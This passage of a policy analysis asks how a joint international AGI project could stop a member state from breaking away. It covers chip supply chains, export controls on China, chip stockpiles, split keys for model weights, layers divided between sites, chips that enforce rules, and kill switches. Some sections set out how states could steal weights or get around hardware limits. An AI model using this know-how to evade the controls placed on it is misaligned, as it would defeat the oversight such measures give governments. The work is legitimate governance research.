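Low military value explains the outcomes a little better. The F-35 is the only weapon among the seven projects, and the United States expelled Turkey specifically to protect the aircraft's secrets. Some civilian projects survived and others did not, so low military value may be necessary for cooperation to survive a quarrel, but it is not enough. Even a civilian project can have partners that do military work. Rosatom, which oversaw the ITER magnet, also makes conventional weapons technology for Russia's war, according to RUSI's *Rosatom is a Military Supplier*, and Lapenko objects that ITER gives Russian institutes access to technology with military uses. An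 advanced AI project would be closer to the F-35 than to ITER in military value, which is a serious reason to doubt that the ITER and space station cases would apply to it.

Technical dependence best fits these cases. The partners stayed together at ITER and on the space station, where their contributions were hardest to replace, and separated where other suppliers were available or the partner had supplied mostly money. ExoMars is the exception, and it suggests that the speed and severity of the harm from a split also matter. Storing the rover delayed its mission, whereas the space station would fall out of orbit without engines.

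Dependence doesn't fully explain why Russia is still in ITER either. The Russian magnet arrived long ago, and other members make some of the same kinds of equipment that Russia still owes, such as the gyrotrons that heat the gas with microwaves. If dependence were the only reason, Europe should have become readier to push Russia out. The treaty, the EU's exemption and habit are probably part of the explanation.

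Seven cases are too few to show how much each explanation contributes, particularly as five involve the same country and the same war. Parts that were replaced can also look more replaceable in hindsight than they did at the time. The cases are more useful as counterexamples to general claims. The ExoMars partners split even though a critical part was at stake, and FAIR's ban on expulsion did not keep a partner's work in the project. Turkey's removal shows that the prospect of losing billions in contracts does not always restrain a government.

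No member of the seven projects could have gained a decisive advantage by leaving, so they don't show how states would respond to the temptation that matters most for AI. They do give some idea of how long rebuilding takes, which depended heavily on who would help. The United States moved Turkey's share of the F-35 to new suppliers in about three years, mostly by giving more work to existing industry, and ESA could turn to NASA and SpaceX. Iran had only smugglers and took about two decades. A state that broke away from an AI project could therefore rebuild much faster if countries outside the project were willing to supply it.

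## How quickly could a country replace its partners' share of the chip supply chain?

A state that broke away from a joint AI project would find very few outsiders able to help it make advanced chips. Companies in the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan control most of the essential steps, and China refines most of the rare-earth metals the industry needs.

### Making an AI chip

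Engineers at a company such as Nvidia first arrange tens of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the calculating, using design software that comes almost entirely from three suppliers. A factory then builds the design in layers on a silicon disc called a wafer. For each layer, it coats the wafer with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light, and a lithography machine projects a pattern onto the coating. Other machines etch the pattern into the wafer and deposit new material.

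The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML had built machines that use it until a Chinese prototype appeared, according to Newser's *China Is Working on a 'Manhattan Project' for Chips* (2025). Older machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a longer wavelength, and can print almost as finely by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and ruins more chips.

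An AI processor also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), made of memory chips stacked to feed it data quickly. A packaging plant mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a thin piece of silicon full of wiring. If any of these steps stops, no finished chips come out.

| Step | Leading suppliers | How many could a customer turn to? |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys and Cadence (US), Siemens (Germany, with its chip software business run from the US) | Three |
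| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | One |
| Mirrors for those machines | Zeiss (Germany) | One |
| Making the most advanced processors | TSMC (Taiwan), with Samsung and Intel well behind | One at large scale |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Three |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with smaller rivals | One or two at large scale |
| Photoresist for EUV | Several companies, mostly Japanese | A few, nearly all in one country |
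| Refined rare earths | Chinese companies | Many companies, but one dominant country |

SK Hynix received 50% of spending on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and Micron 18% (Popa, *CXMT to start AI memory production*, 2026). China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Makers of lithography machines need rare-earth magnets for the motors that position the wafers.

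The countries in this supply chain already depend on one another, though nobody planned it as a safeguard. To build an EUV machine, the Dutch company ASML needs mirrors from Zeiss and lasers from Trumpf, both German companies, and a light source that its own subsidiary develops in California. The Dutch government can therefore keep the machines from the United States, and the United States can stop ASML from building them. The United States has used this kind of influence to persuade the Netherlands not to license EUV machines for China, and ASML has never delivered one there.

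The dependence is uneven, however. The United States could leave a project and keep Nvidia, Micron, the design software and some of the largest makers of chip factory equipment, but it would lack new EUV machines and most of the factories that make its best processors. China would lose nearly all the most advanced steps, and its bargaining power would come mainly from its hold on materials. The Netherlands could stop everyone else from expanding but could not make an AI chip by itself, which is close to ideal for a member of an interlocked project.

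### Four years of export controls on China

Export controls on China are the best available evidence of how long rebuilding would take, because they deprived a large, rich and determined country of several parts of the supply chain at once. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. Japan and the Netherlands restricted exports of some of their chipmaking machines in 2023, and the United States added high-bandwidth memory (HBM) to its controls in December 2024.

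China's experience is an imperfect guide to how long another country would need. China had been spending heavily on its own chip industry since 2014, which suggests that a country without that head start might take longer. Smugglers and front companies have also got around the export controls, which suggests that China would have taken longer under a complete cutoff.

**Processors.** Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, hopes to replace Nvidia in China and plans to start selling its next model, the Ascend 960, in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Peddie's *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026) reports that Huawei moved up the release of the version for training models by nine months but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand. Huawei also claims that its chips now outsell Nvidia's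 in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). The claim is plausible but is weak evidence of quality, since Nvidia's chief executive admitted that his company's share of the Chinese market had dropped to zero, Tom's Hardware reported.

Independent estimates are much less flattering. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, calculates that Huawei's current flagship, the Ascend 950, does about half as many calculations per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, the year the controls started. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei's at less than 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. Epoch AI also estimates that Huawei accounts for roughly 80% of Chinese production, which would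 put China as a whole at about 5% of Nvidia's output.

Huawei partly makes up for weak chips by connecting more of them. It plans to ship systems this year that join up to 8,192 chips, while Nvidia's fastest network joins 72. Epoch AI considers this the area where Huawei competes best, but Huawei has not published measurements of how well such large systems work. Software is another obstacle. The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia.

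Even Huawei's best chip of 2025 relied on foreign parts, with processors from TSMC and memory from SK Hynix and Samsung. Epoch AI reports that Huawei bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company in 2024. The Decoder reports an estimate that Huawei has stockpiled more than 2.9 million TSMC-made processor dies, the individual pieces of silicon cut from a wafer.

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, is taking over this work. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, conservatively estimated that SMIC's advanced lines would handle 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and concluded that SMIC would no longer be the bottleneck. But according to Tom's Hardware, SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei processor, while TSMC needs about three for similar chips. SMIC's densest process fits half as many transistors into a given area as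 the one Nvidia uses for its newest chips.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is now the tightest limit on Chinese AI chip output. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of it in the last months of 2024, just before the American restrictions took effect, and Epoch AI expects this stock to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips Huawei should make this year, only about 240,000 will use Chinese-made HBM. Another 750,000 will use slower memory, which is better suited to running models than training them, and the rest will use stockpiled or smuggled HBM.

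CXMT, China's biggest memory maker, plans to start producing an advanced type of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) called HBM3E by the end of 2026. Popa, citing two people who spoke to Reuters, reports that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's chips work, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix. In tests, its memory also performed more like the previous generation. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

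**Lithography.** China began limited production of its own advanced DUV machines in July 2026, according to Li (2026) in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*. James (2026) found in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* that China makes about five lithography machines a year, against 130 at ASML. China's leading model also contains Zeiss lenses of a kind sold only to ASML, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, so China still depends on a supplier from the other side to build it.

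EUV is much harder. In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* reported that scientists in Shenzhen had built a prototype machine. Former ASML engineers worked on it under false names and used parts from older ASML machines, according to Semafor's *China advances on its AI ‘Manhattan Project’* (2025). The prototype produced EUV light but no working chips. The government aims to make chips with it by 2028, according to StratNews Global's *China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ Targets Semiconductors*, while SlashGear's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Could Close The Gap In AI Race* gives 2030.

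In October 2026 the start-up Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that it said used 90% Chinese components and would be ready for commercial use in three to five years. It ran at 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li 2026), whereas ASML's machines run at several hundred. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo 2026) doubted that China could build a commercially useful machine within a decade. One of them, a Korean professor who specialises in EUV, thought the announcements were partly meant to persuade the United States and its allies that restrictions were pointless. ASML's own history supports the experts' doubts, since it built its first EUV prototype in 2001 and the first phones with chips made this way went on sale in 2019.

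China learned to make usable AI chips within a few years, largely by getting more out of DUV machines it had already bought. Matching the leaders is taking much longer. If Chinese memory production grows to the very optimistic level that Epoch AI considered for 2030, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s that year, eight years after the export controls began. That is at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

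A state that had skilled companies of its own when it left a joint project might move faster than China has. It could also use the project's best model to speed up the engineering, which estimates based on China's past pace don't account for.

### Rare earths and the truce

China has shown that a country with a weak position in chips can still put pressure on the rest of the chain. In April 2025 it began requiring a licence for each export of seven rare-earth elements, including dysprosium and terbium, which help strong magnets work at high temperatures. Within weeks carmakers were short of magnets, and in May Ford closed a factory in Chicago for a week. American officials had meanwhile restricted the sale of chip design software to China. They lifted that restriction in July, after Beijing agreed to approve more rare-earth exports.

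That October, Beijing added five more elements to its controls and, for the first time, extended them to products made abroad with Chinese rare earths. Exports for use in the most advanced chips would have needed individual approval. The Busan truce suspended these measures for a year.

On 9 November 2026 China extended its pause on new rare earth controls by only two months, to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026). Washington formalised its side of the extension, as Fitzgerald (2026) reported in *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months*. A separate pause covers gallium, germanium and antimony, metals used in electronics, and runs until 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). The rare earth pause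 has never covered the licences of April 2025, which Global Rift notes still apply to the original seven elements. These licences allow Beijing to ration deliveries, which makes it harder for American buyers to stockpile.

Both sides had started to reduce their dependence on each other before the truce and have continued since. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to buy $400 million of shares in MP Materials, which runs the main American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price for ten years. The company plans to open a large magnet factory in 2028. The Australian company Lynas began separating dysprosium and terbium in Malaysia in 2025.

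China hurried as well, even when Washington became more willing to sell. In 2025 China told its technology companies to stop buying some Nvidia chips they could still legally import. Since January 2026 the United States has considered licences for certain faster chips case by case, but it caps shipments and sets other conditions that, according to Forkast, make the market unattractive to Nvidia. Analysts cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect Chinese-made chips to supply 90% of the country's AI market. CXMT's decision to start making HBM while most of its chips fail is an example of a country paying extra for independence.

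Both governments responded to a cutoff by looking for substitutes, as Beijing had after Washington cut off ZTE. How fast substitutes weaken a chokepoint depends on the part. After China held back rare earths from Japan during a 2010 dispute, Japan spent more than a decade on new suppliers and recycling, yet it still bought about 60% of its rare earths from China, down from about 90%. But Japanese buyers could return to cheap Chinese supplies soon after the dispute, so they had less reason to hurry than a country at the start of an AI race would.

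Rare earths probably give China less leverage in the long run than EUV machines or HBM give their suppliers. Other countries have the ore, the refining methods are old, and the quantities are small enough for a government to buy several years' supply if it can get the licences. China's advantage comes largely from low prices and experience, and subsidies can overcome the price advantage. In a joint AI project, China would need to control something harder to replace if its partners were to depend on it for as long as it depended on them.

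### What self-sufficiency would cost

In April 2021, the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chip industry's trade body, estimated that building a complete supply chain in each major region to meet its own demand would require at least $1 trillion in additional upfront investment and raise chip prices by 35% to 65%. They also estimated that if Taiwan's chip factories were lost for good, other countries would need at least three years and $350 billion to replace their capacity.

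Both figures predate the AI chip boom and are now too low for a country that wants to lead in AI. Epoch AI expects the three leading HBM makers alone to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on factories through 2030. The trade body represents companies that profit from selling worldwide, so it had a reason to make self-sufficiency look expensive. But TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, was more pessimistic, arguing in October 2021 that the United States could spend hundreds of billions of dollars and still have an incomplete supply chain with high costs.

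TSMC's factory in Arizona gives some idea of how long it takes to build a leading chip factory when the leading company is willing to help. TSMC announced the factory in May 2020 and began making advanced chips there in volume in late 2024. In October 2025 the factory produced its first wafer for Nvidia's Blackwell, a leading AI chip, but the wafer still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. The American government had promised billions of dollars in subsidies, and TSMC had sent experienced engineers and was copying a process it already ran at home. A state that had just broken its agreement with Taiwan or its allies could not expect such help, so four and a half years is a reasonable lower limit for building a new leading factory and reaching volume production.

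Cost is therefore unlikely to deter a breakout by a great power. The United States or China could afford a trillion dollars spread over several years if its government believed that its security was at stake. Money can't eliminate the delay in replacing partners' share of the supply chain, but a country could shorten that delay by preparing in advance.

### How far a stockpile goes

A country whose chip supply is cut off can keep using the chips it already has until they break or become too slow to be worth their electricity. The cutoff limits growth, and its full effect takes years to appear.

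Suppose a project has two halves, a member that leaves and the partners it leaves behind, and each half has 10 million AI chips of equal speed. Every chip lasts exactly five years. Both sides had been buying 50% more chips each year than the year before, so their stocks had also been growing by 50% a year. If $P$ is the number that the member bought in the last year before the split, its stock is

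$$P\left(1 + \frac{1}{1.5} + \frac{1}{1.5^2} + \frac{1}{1.5^3} + \frac{1}{1.5^4}\right) \approx 2.6P.$$

For a stock of 10 million, $P$ is about 3.8 million. Most of the member's chips are therefore new. About 0.8 million are in their fifth year, and the member loses only these in the first year after the cutoff. The partners' stocks meanwhile keep growing by 50% a year.

| Years after the cutoff | Member's working chips (million) | Partners' working chips (million) | Member's share of partners' capacity |
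|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 100% |
| 1 | 9.2 | 15.0 | 62% |
| 2 | 8.1 | 22.5 | 36% |
| 3 | 6.4 | 33.8 | 19% |
| 4 | 3.8 | 50.6 | 8% |
| 5 | 0 | 75.9 | 0% |

After a year the member still has 92% of its chips, which is plenty to train a large model. After three years it has less than a fifth of its partners' capacity. The cutoff is more powerful when computing capacity grows faster. If capacity doubled every year, roughly the pace Epoch AI expects for Nvidia's output between 2026 and 2028, the member would have 48% of its partners' capacity after one year and 23% after two.

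Having its own factory would help the member very little at first. If it could make chips at 4% of the rate at which its partners receive them, about the ratio of Huawei's output to Nvidia's, it would have 63% of their capacity after a year instead of 62%.

Hoarding chips would help the member much more. If it had 5.8 million extra chips in storage when it left, it could match its partners' growth for a year, delaying the decline in the table by that long. That would be 1.5 times as many chips as it had bought in the year before the split, so inspectors who counted chips should notice the hoard. Parts are easier to hide or explain, and Huawei's stockpiles of processors and HBM kept its production going for about two years after Washington restricted HBM.

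In practice, chips do not all fail at exactly five years, and owners can run old ones for longer if they accept higher electricity bills. Both sides would also need spare parts, and the partners might lose access to a component that only the departing member made. These complications could move the figures by a year or so in either direction, but a cutoff would still take time to hurt. That delay matters most if the decisive model is only months away.

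## Can data centres and AI models be divided so that no country can run them alone?

A member that leaves when the decisive model is only months away can do without new chips if it has the model. Its partners would therefore want to withhold the model as well as chips, but a model is harder to withhold than a physical part such as a magnet. When South Korea took over two sectors of ITER's vacuum vessel, it had the drawings and still needed years to make the sectors. Weights, code and methods can easily be copied, so partners can withhold only what the departing member never had in usable form.

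### Code and know-how

Withholding code would probably delay a breakaway country by less than a year. According to Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, Macrocosmos, a company that trains models on scattered computers, built a new training system from scratch in under a year. Another such company, Pluralis, replaced software libraries that took many years to mature and usually rely on hundreds or thousands of volunteers to maintain them. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, says an existing library, HiveMind, made this possible with limited resources. A government would probably be faster, because it could hire many more engineers and use AI agents to write much of the code.

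A member that had never seen its partners' code would have to work out what that code did, and an error in training code may show up only after an expensive run has gone wrong. Several months is therefore a safer estimate than a few weeks.

Engineers take their know-how with them when they go home, and much of it is knowing what not to try. According to Cruz, Macrocosmos ran more than 700 controlled experiments on a small model between August 2025 and April 2026 before trying a much larger one. An engineer who took part could tell a new team which methods worked and save it most of those eight months.

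How much a national team knows when it goes home depends on how the project organises its staff. If every group mixes nationalities, each country's engineers learn something about every part of the project, and their government could resume work almost at once. If each country has its own speciality, a returning team would have to repeat its partners' experiments, which might take several months. But engineers who can't discuss their work make mistakes like the Airbus A380's wiring, which didn't fit, and colleagues who share a building tend to talk anyway.

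### Splitting the key to the weights

The weights are the most expensive information to recreate, because a member without them has to repeat the training. A member that left with half of the project's chips would need about 200 days to repeat a run that had taken the whole project 100 days.

For its rule that two thirds of the founders must agree before anyone can unlock the weights, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* suggests a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any two of three countries should be able to recover it. The project picks another number at random, say 5, and uses both to define a line:

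$$f(x) = 7 + 5x, \qquad f(1) = 12, \quad f(2) = 17, \quad f(3) = 22.$$

It gives one of the three values to each country and destroys the line. The countries holding 12 and 17 can see that the line rises by 5 at each step, so they can follow it back to the key, 7, at $x = 0$. A country holding only 12 cannot find the key, because a line through that one point could start from any key. Real systems use the remainders after dividing by a large prime number, so that one share makes no key more likely than another.

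With nine founders, a two-thirds rule means that any six can recover the key. The line becomes a curve that takes at least six points to determine. Any four founders could keep the weights locked, but the United States could not do so alone, because the other eight could open them. The project would split the short key instead of the weights, because each share is as long as the secret it protects. It would need careful backups, since losing four shares would lock the weights permanently.

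Splitting the key protects a model's weights in storage, but they ordinarily have to be decrypted in a chip's memory when the model runs, because the chip multiplies the input by the weights. A project with many users would have decrypted copies in all its data centres, and a government that copied one could keep it after its partners withdrew consent. The two-thirds rule would therefore work best for a finished model that the members had not yet agreed to use.

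Cryptographers can avoid unlocking the weights by computing directly on the shares. To add two secret numbers, each country adds the shares it holds. Multiplication is harder. The usual method, as *SecureRouter* (2026) describes it, needs random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c$, which the countries also hold only as shares. To multiply a weight $x$ by an input $y$, they reveal $x-a$ and $y-b$ to each other and use the identity

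$$xy = c + (x-a)\,b + (y-b)\,a + (x-a)(y-b).$$

If $x$ is 6, $y$ is 7, $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 3, the countries see only the differences $x - a$ and $y - b$, which are both 4. The right-hand side is 6 + 12 + 8 + 16 = 42, and neither country has learned $x$ or $y$.

A large model performs enormous numbers of multiplications for every word, and the countries would have to exchange messages throughout. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports one of the faster systems of this type. Two servers with high-end chips took about three seconds to process 128 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, using BERT-large, a 2018 Google model with about 340 million weights. They exchanged 2.4 gigabytes of data and used 37 gigabytes of keys prepared for that one calculation. Today's leading models are probably at least a thousand times larger. According to *SharedRequest* (2026), the overhead of such methods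 limits their practical use. The security proof in *FuseFSS* also assumes that both sides follow the procedure and only try to learn from what they see, which may be too optimistic for rival states.

### Dividing the model between sites

Engineers already train single models across distant data centres, but the most developed methods give each site a full copy of the model. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system in which groups of chips train separate copies and regularly merge what they have learned. Models with up to 9 billion weights performed as well as conventionally trained ones, and the system needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth. Google DeepMind (2026) also trained a 12-billion-weight model across four American regions over links of two to five gigabits a second. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin and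 colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-weight model over the internet. According to Cruz, every participant again had a full copy. These methods would suit a project with data centres in several countries, but a member that left would already have the model.

To divide control, a project would have to give each site only some of the model's layers, the successive stages of its calculation. Each site would send its results to the next, and during training the corrections would travel back the same way. This requires far more traffic between sites. Snewin gives the example of a model with 7.5 billion weights in 32 layers. Passing one text from one layer to the next means sending 67 megabytes, which takes about five seconds on an ordinary internet connection of 100 megabits a second. A full pass takes about three minutes, compared with 0.18 seconds inside a data centre. Pluralis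 compresses the traffic about a hundredfold, so each transfer takes about 0.05 seconds.

Training runs on split models have grown quickly since 2025. The three Pluralis runs below come from the company's *What is Agora?*. Orion-100B is the large model that Macrocosmos tried after its experiments.

| Run | Date | Weights (billion) | Training text (billion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 | 36.6 |
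| Pluralis-8B | May 2026 | 8 | 531.8 |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 | 1.1 |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 | 62.4 |

Orion-100B was trained on 48 Nvidia chips in five American data centres, and Cruz reports that training ran about 65% as fast as it would have in one place. For the 8-billion-weight run, Pluralis's live dashboard showed 4.27 tokens a second per unit of computing power, about 63% of the 6.74 for a single well-connected server. At those speeds, a run that takes 100 days in one place would take a little over 150.

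Both companies have a commercial interest in promoting training over the internet, and neither result is close to the scale that a joint project would need. Training of Orion-100B stopped after about two days to save money, by which point the model had processed roughly a thousandth as much text as one of Google's much smaller test models. In the dashboard's snapshot, Pluralis itself was supplying 92% of the computing power, so the run barely tested cooperation between strangers. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* found that the largest models trained this way had used about a thousandth as much computing as leading centralised ones. Governments could remove part of the obstacle by laying much faster cables than these companies had.

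Faster cables would help less once the model was in use, because each new token has to pass through every site before the model can start on the next. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. If half the layers were on the American east coast and half in the Netherlands, each token would travel about 12,000 kilometres there and back, which would take at least 0.06 seconds. A single conversation could produce at most about 16 tokens a second, and fewer if the route also went through Japan. Software that guesses several tokens at once would speed this up, and the sites could serve many conversations in parallel. But AI agents that do long research tasks one step at a time would be much slower than a rival's agents running in one building.

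A member could also try to collect its partners' layers, by stealing them or by being assigned different layers over time. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) proposes changing the numbers at the boundaries between sites every 30 seconds or so, in ways that cancel out. Suppose a Dutch site multiplies by 6 and a Japanese site by 5, for a combined factor of 30. If the Dutch site changes to 12 and the Japanese site to 2.5, the result is still 30. A thief who combines yesterday's Dutch 6 with today's Japanese 2.5 gets 15 instead of 30. The real system does this with large grids of random numbers.

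In tests on models with up to about a billion weights, 10,000 such changes left the output almost unchanged and added about 3% to response times and 1.6% to training time. An attacker who collected all the layers at different moments still needed at least 60% of the original computing to make them work together. Long and colleagues simulated these tests on a single machine. They also assumed that no participant controlled a large share of the computers, because their system assigns layers at random. A government with half of the project's chips would break that assumption. The project could instead fix each country's layers by treaty, and the changing numbers would then mainly protect against theft.

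Long and colleagues warn that a model that exists nowhere in full is hard to inspect, test for safety or switch off. That would be a serious drawback for a project that governments founded partly for safety. The members could assemble the whole model in one place for testing, but whoever controlled that place could then copy it. Dividing the layers also does not stop a member from training its own model on the joint model's answers, as researchers have done with translation systems.

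### Rules built into chips

Rules enforced by hardware would let a site run the whole model without its owner being able to read the weights. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small second processor. This processor would check all data entering or leaving the chip and encrypt the weights before they left, so that only approved chips could read them. If someone opened the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues think some version is feasible but expect early ones to compromise on security.

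The second processor could also enforce rules that several states had to sign, such as a ban on large training runs without joint approval. Each set of rules would expire after a fixed time, perhaps three months, and the chip would stop working unless its owner installed a newly signed set. This could make a breakout much slower. In the stockpile example, a member cut off from new chips still had 92% of its old ones after a year. If its partners could refuse to sign new rules, it would lose the use of all its restricted chips within three months and have to replace them, which could take years for a country without advanced chip factories.

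But any state whose signature was essential could use it for extortion. Aarne and Petrie would therefore require every approving state to sign a change in the rules, but let fewer of them extend the existing rules. If one signature can extend the rules, a departing state that is an approver can renew its own chips, so the expiry does not deter it from leaving. If the United States and China are the only approvers and both must sign, either can shut down the other. Three blocs with a two-signature rule would avoid both problems, although two of them could act together against the third.

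A state might also agree to stricter rules in public while secretly extending the old ones for some of its own data centres. Chips could report which rules they were following, but the state could claim that some chips had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each state sign with a device that numbers its signatures and will not issue conflicting ones, though the details need more research. They also suggest that chips without current approval might drop to a limited mode that still runs most everyday AI but cannot be used to develop new models. This would make a shutdown less damaging and therefore less useful for extortion, but they expect it to be too difficult for early versions of the technology.

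New rules on chips would also take years to matter, because nearly all existing chips would be exempt. If the world's stock of AI chips grew by 50% a year, each chip lasted five years and every new one were restricted, restricted chips would make up about 38% of the stock after one year and 81% after three.

Aarne and Petrie concede that a state able to make its own chips could leave gradually by producing unrestricted ones, but they think this would at least give the others time to react. They also suggest spreading the chip supply chain so that no state or bloc could make advanced chips alone, and note that no state can do so today. Hardware rules therefore depend on the same foreign factories and machines as an ordinary export cutoff, but unlike a cutoff, they restrict the chips a member already has as well as new ones.

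### Inspection or binding rules

Aarne and Petrie think an agreement based on inspection, or on chips that only report what they are doing, would probably be more stable than one based on binding rules. Binding rules look safer because a government can't simply decide to ignore them. But if one side is caught breaking an inspection or reporting agreement, the other can abandon the limits the same day, so the cheater gains only a short lead.

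Under binding rules, a state might secretly get around the limits on its own chips while its rivals remained bound by theirs. The rivals would need time to free their chips, and the cheater could refuse to sign any rule change that would help them. In the payoff model, the defector's chance of winning might stay near 50% if the breach were detected quickly, but a secret workaround could raise it above the threshold at which leaving becomes worthwhile.

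Inspection is also risky because both sides keep large numbers of unrestricted chips and could start a very fast race as soon as the agreement failed. Aarne and Petrie accept that binding rules would be better if brief cheating could win a decisive advantage before anyone responded. In April 2025 they thought that the cheating would have to succeed within hours, and that this was not very plausible. Their conclusion weakens as AI gets better at speeding up its own development, because even a short lead would then be worth more.

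Their comparison is also mainly about secret cheating by states with separate AI programmes. A member of a joint project might leave openly, and inspections would do little to slow it down. Approvals that expire would slow it down, unless someone had found a way around them. Aarne and Petrie suggest a compromise in which chips block a few especially dangerous kinds of training, and states report test results for the rest. A joint project could similarly use the chips to enforce only the essential rules, such as a ban on moving weights off them, and leave the rest to inspectors, so that one hidden flaw would do less damage.

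### When the host seizes the site

A seizure by the United States, which Forethought fears, would be hard to guard against. A RAND report cited in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) found that, without government help, it may be impossible to stop determined states from stealing model weights. In a seizure, the US government would be taking the weights instead of helping to protect them.

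Forethought's main answer is the shared kill switches, but it admits that the United States plausibly "wouldn't stand for this", since any of eight smaller countries could then shut down American data centres. Lukas Finnveden suggested a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. If ownership followed the founders' shares of the project and every site had the same mix, the other eight founders could destroy only about 22% of the chips on American soil, which would hardly slow the United States down.

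A shutdown switch that needs a signal from abroad can fail if the host cuts the site's connections first. Chips that stop working when approvals stop arriving would avoid this weakness, but a broken cable or a diplomatic quarrel could also shut them down. Three months between approvals would make accidental shutdowns rare but could give the host enough time to finish a training run. Aarne and Petrie suggest about a month for the earliest versions, mainly so that engineers can fix faults quickly.

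| Protection at the site | What the host could use straight away | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chips, code and weights | Nothing it needed to carry on |
| Split key | Chips, code and any model running at the time | Models still locked in storage |
| Layers divided between countries | Chips, code and its own layers | The other layers, and so months of retraining |
| Kill switch that works in time | Buildings and power, with few or no working chips | Replacement chips, if the switch destroyed the old ones |
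| Sealed chips with expiring approvals | Chips, until the approvals ran out | Readable weights, unless it broke into a chip |

Sealed chips would probably do more to protect computing capacity than to protect model weights. Aarne and Petrie point out that extracting a model may require breaking into only one device, while training a new one against the rules would require breaking into a great many. A host that held the chips could spend months on that one device. A project could reduce the damage by keeping its most capable model outside the territory of any member likely to break away, even if that member hosted much of the other computing.

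Replacing lost buildings would delay the host's former partners less than replacing lost chips. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI set up 100,000 Nvidia chips in an old Memphis factory in 122 days, though most large data centres take longer, often because they have to wait for electricity. If the partners lost half of the project's chips but kept their suppliers, and their remaining stock grew by 50% a year, they would need about 20 months to regain the project's former capacity. Most of that time would pass before the cutoff did much harm to the host.

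## Would rival states trust parts made by each other?

In a project between rivals, an adversary may make the equipment that split keys, kill switches and sealed chips depend on. A supplier could build a hidden flaw into its part and use it later to spy or sabotage. Engineers who fit the parts together learn how their rivals' technology works. Dividing the work gives outside attackers more factories and data centres to break into. A partner could also stop the whole project by switching off its part.

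Interlocking gives partners the power to stop the project. Governments have spent heavily to take the same power away from suppliers they distrusted, often without proof that the suppliers had ever misused it.

### Huawei, Nvidia and Anthropic

Huawei sold mobile network equipment cheaply throughout the West until governments began to fear that Beijing could use it to spy on calls or shut networks down. Britain first tried inspecting the equipment. From 2010 Huawei paid for a centre near Oxford where security-cleared staff examined its equipment and code under the supervision of British intelligence. In 2019 the centre's oversight board reported serious defects, which officials blamed on poor engineering rather than on the Chinese state. The board could offer only limited assurance about the risks, partly because inspectors could not confirm that the code they had read was the code running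 in the networks.

In July 2020 Britain ordered operators to remove Huawei from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. Ministers expected this to cost up to £2 billion and to delay 5G by two or three years. American sanctions had cut Huawei off from its usual chips, and British officials doubted that they could vouch for equipment built with replacement chips. Ten years of inspection had not produced lasting trust, because a change of components meant starting the inspection again.

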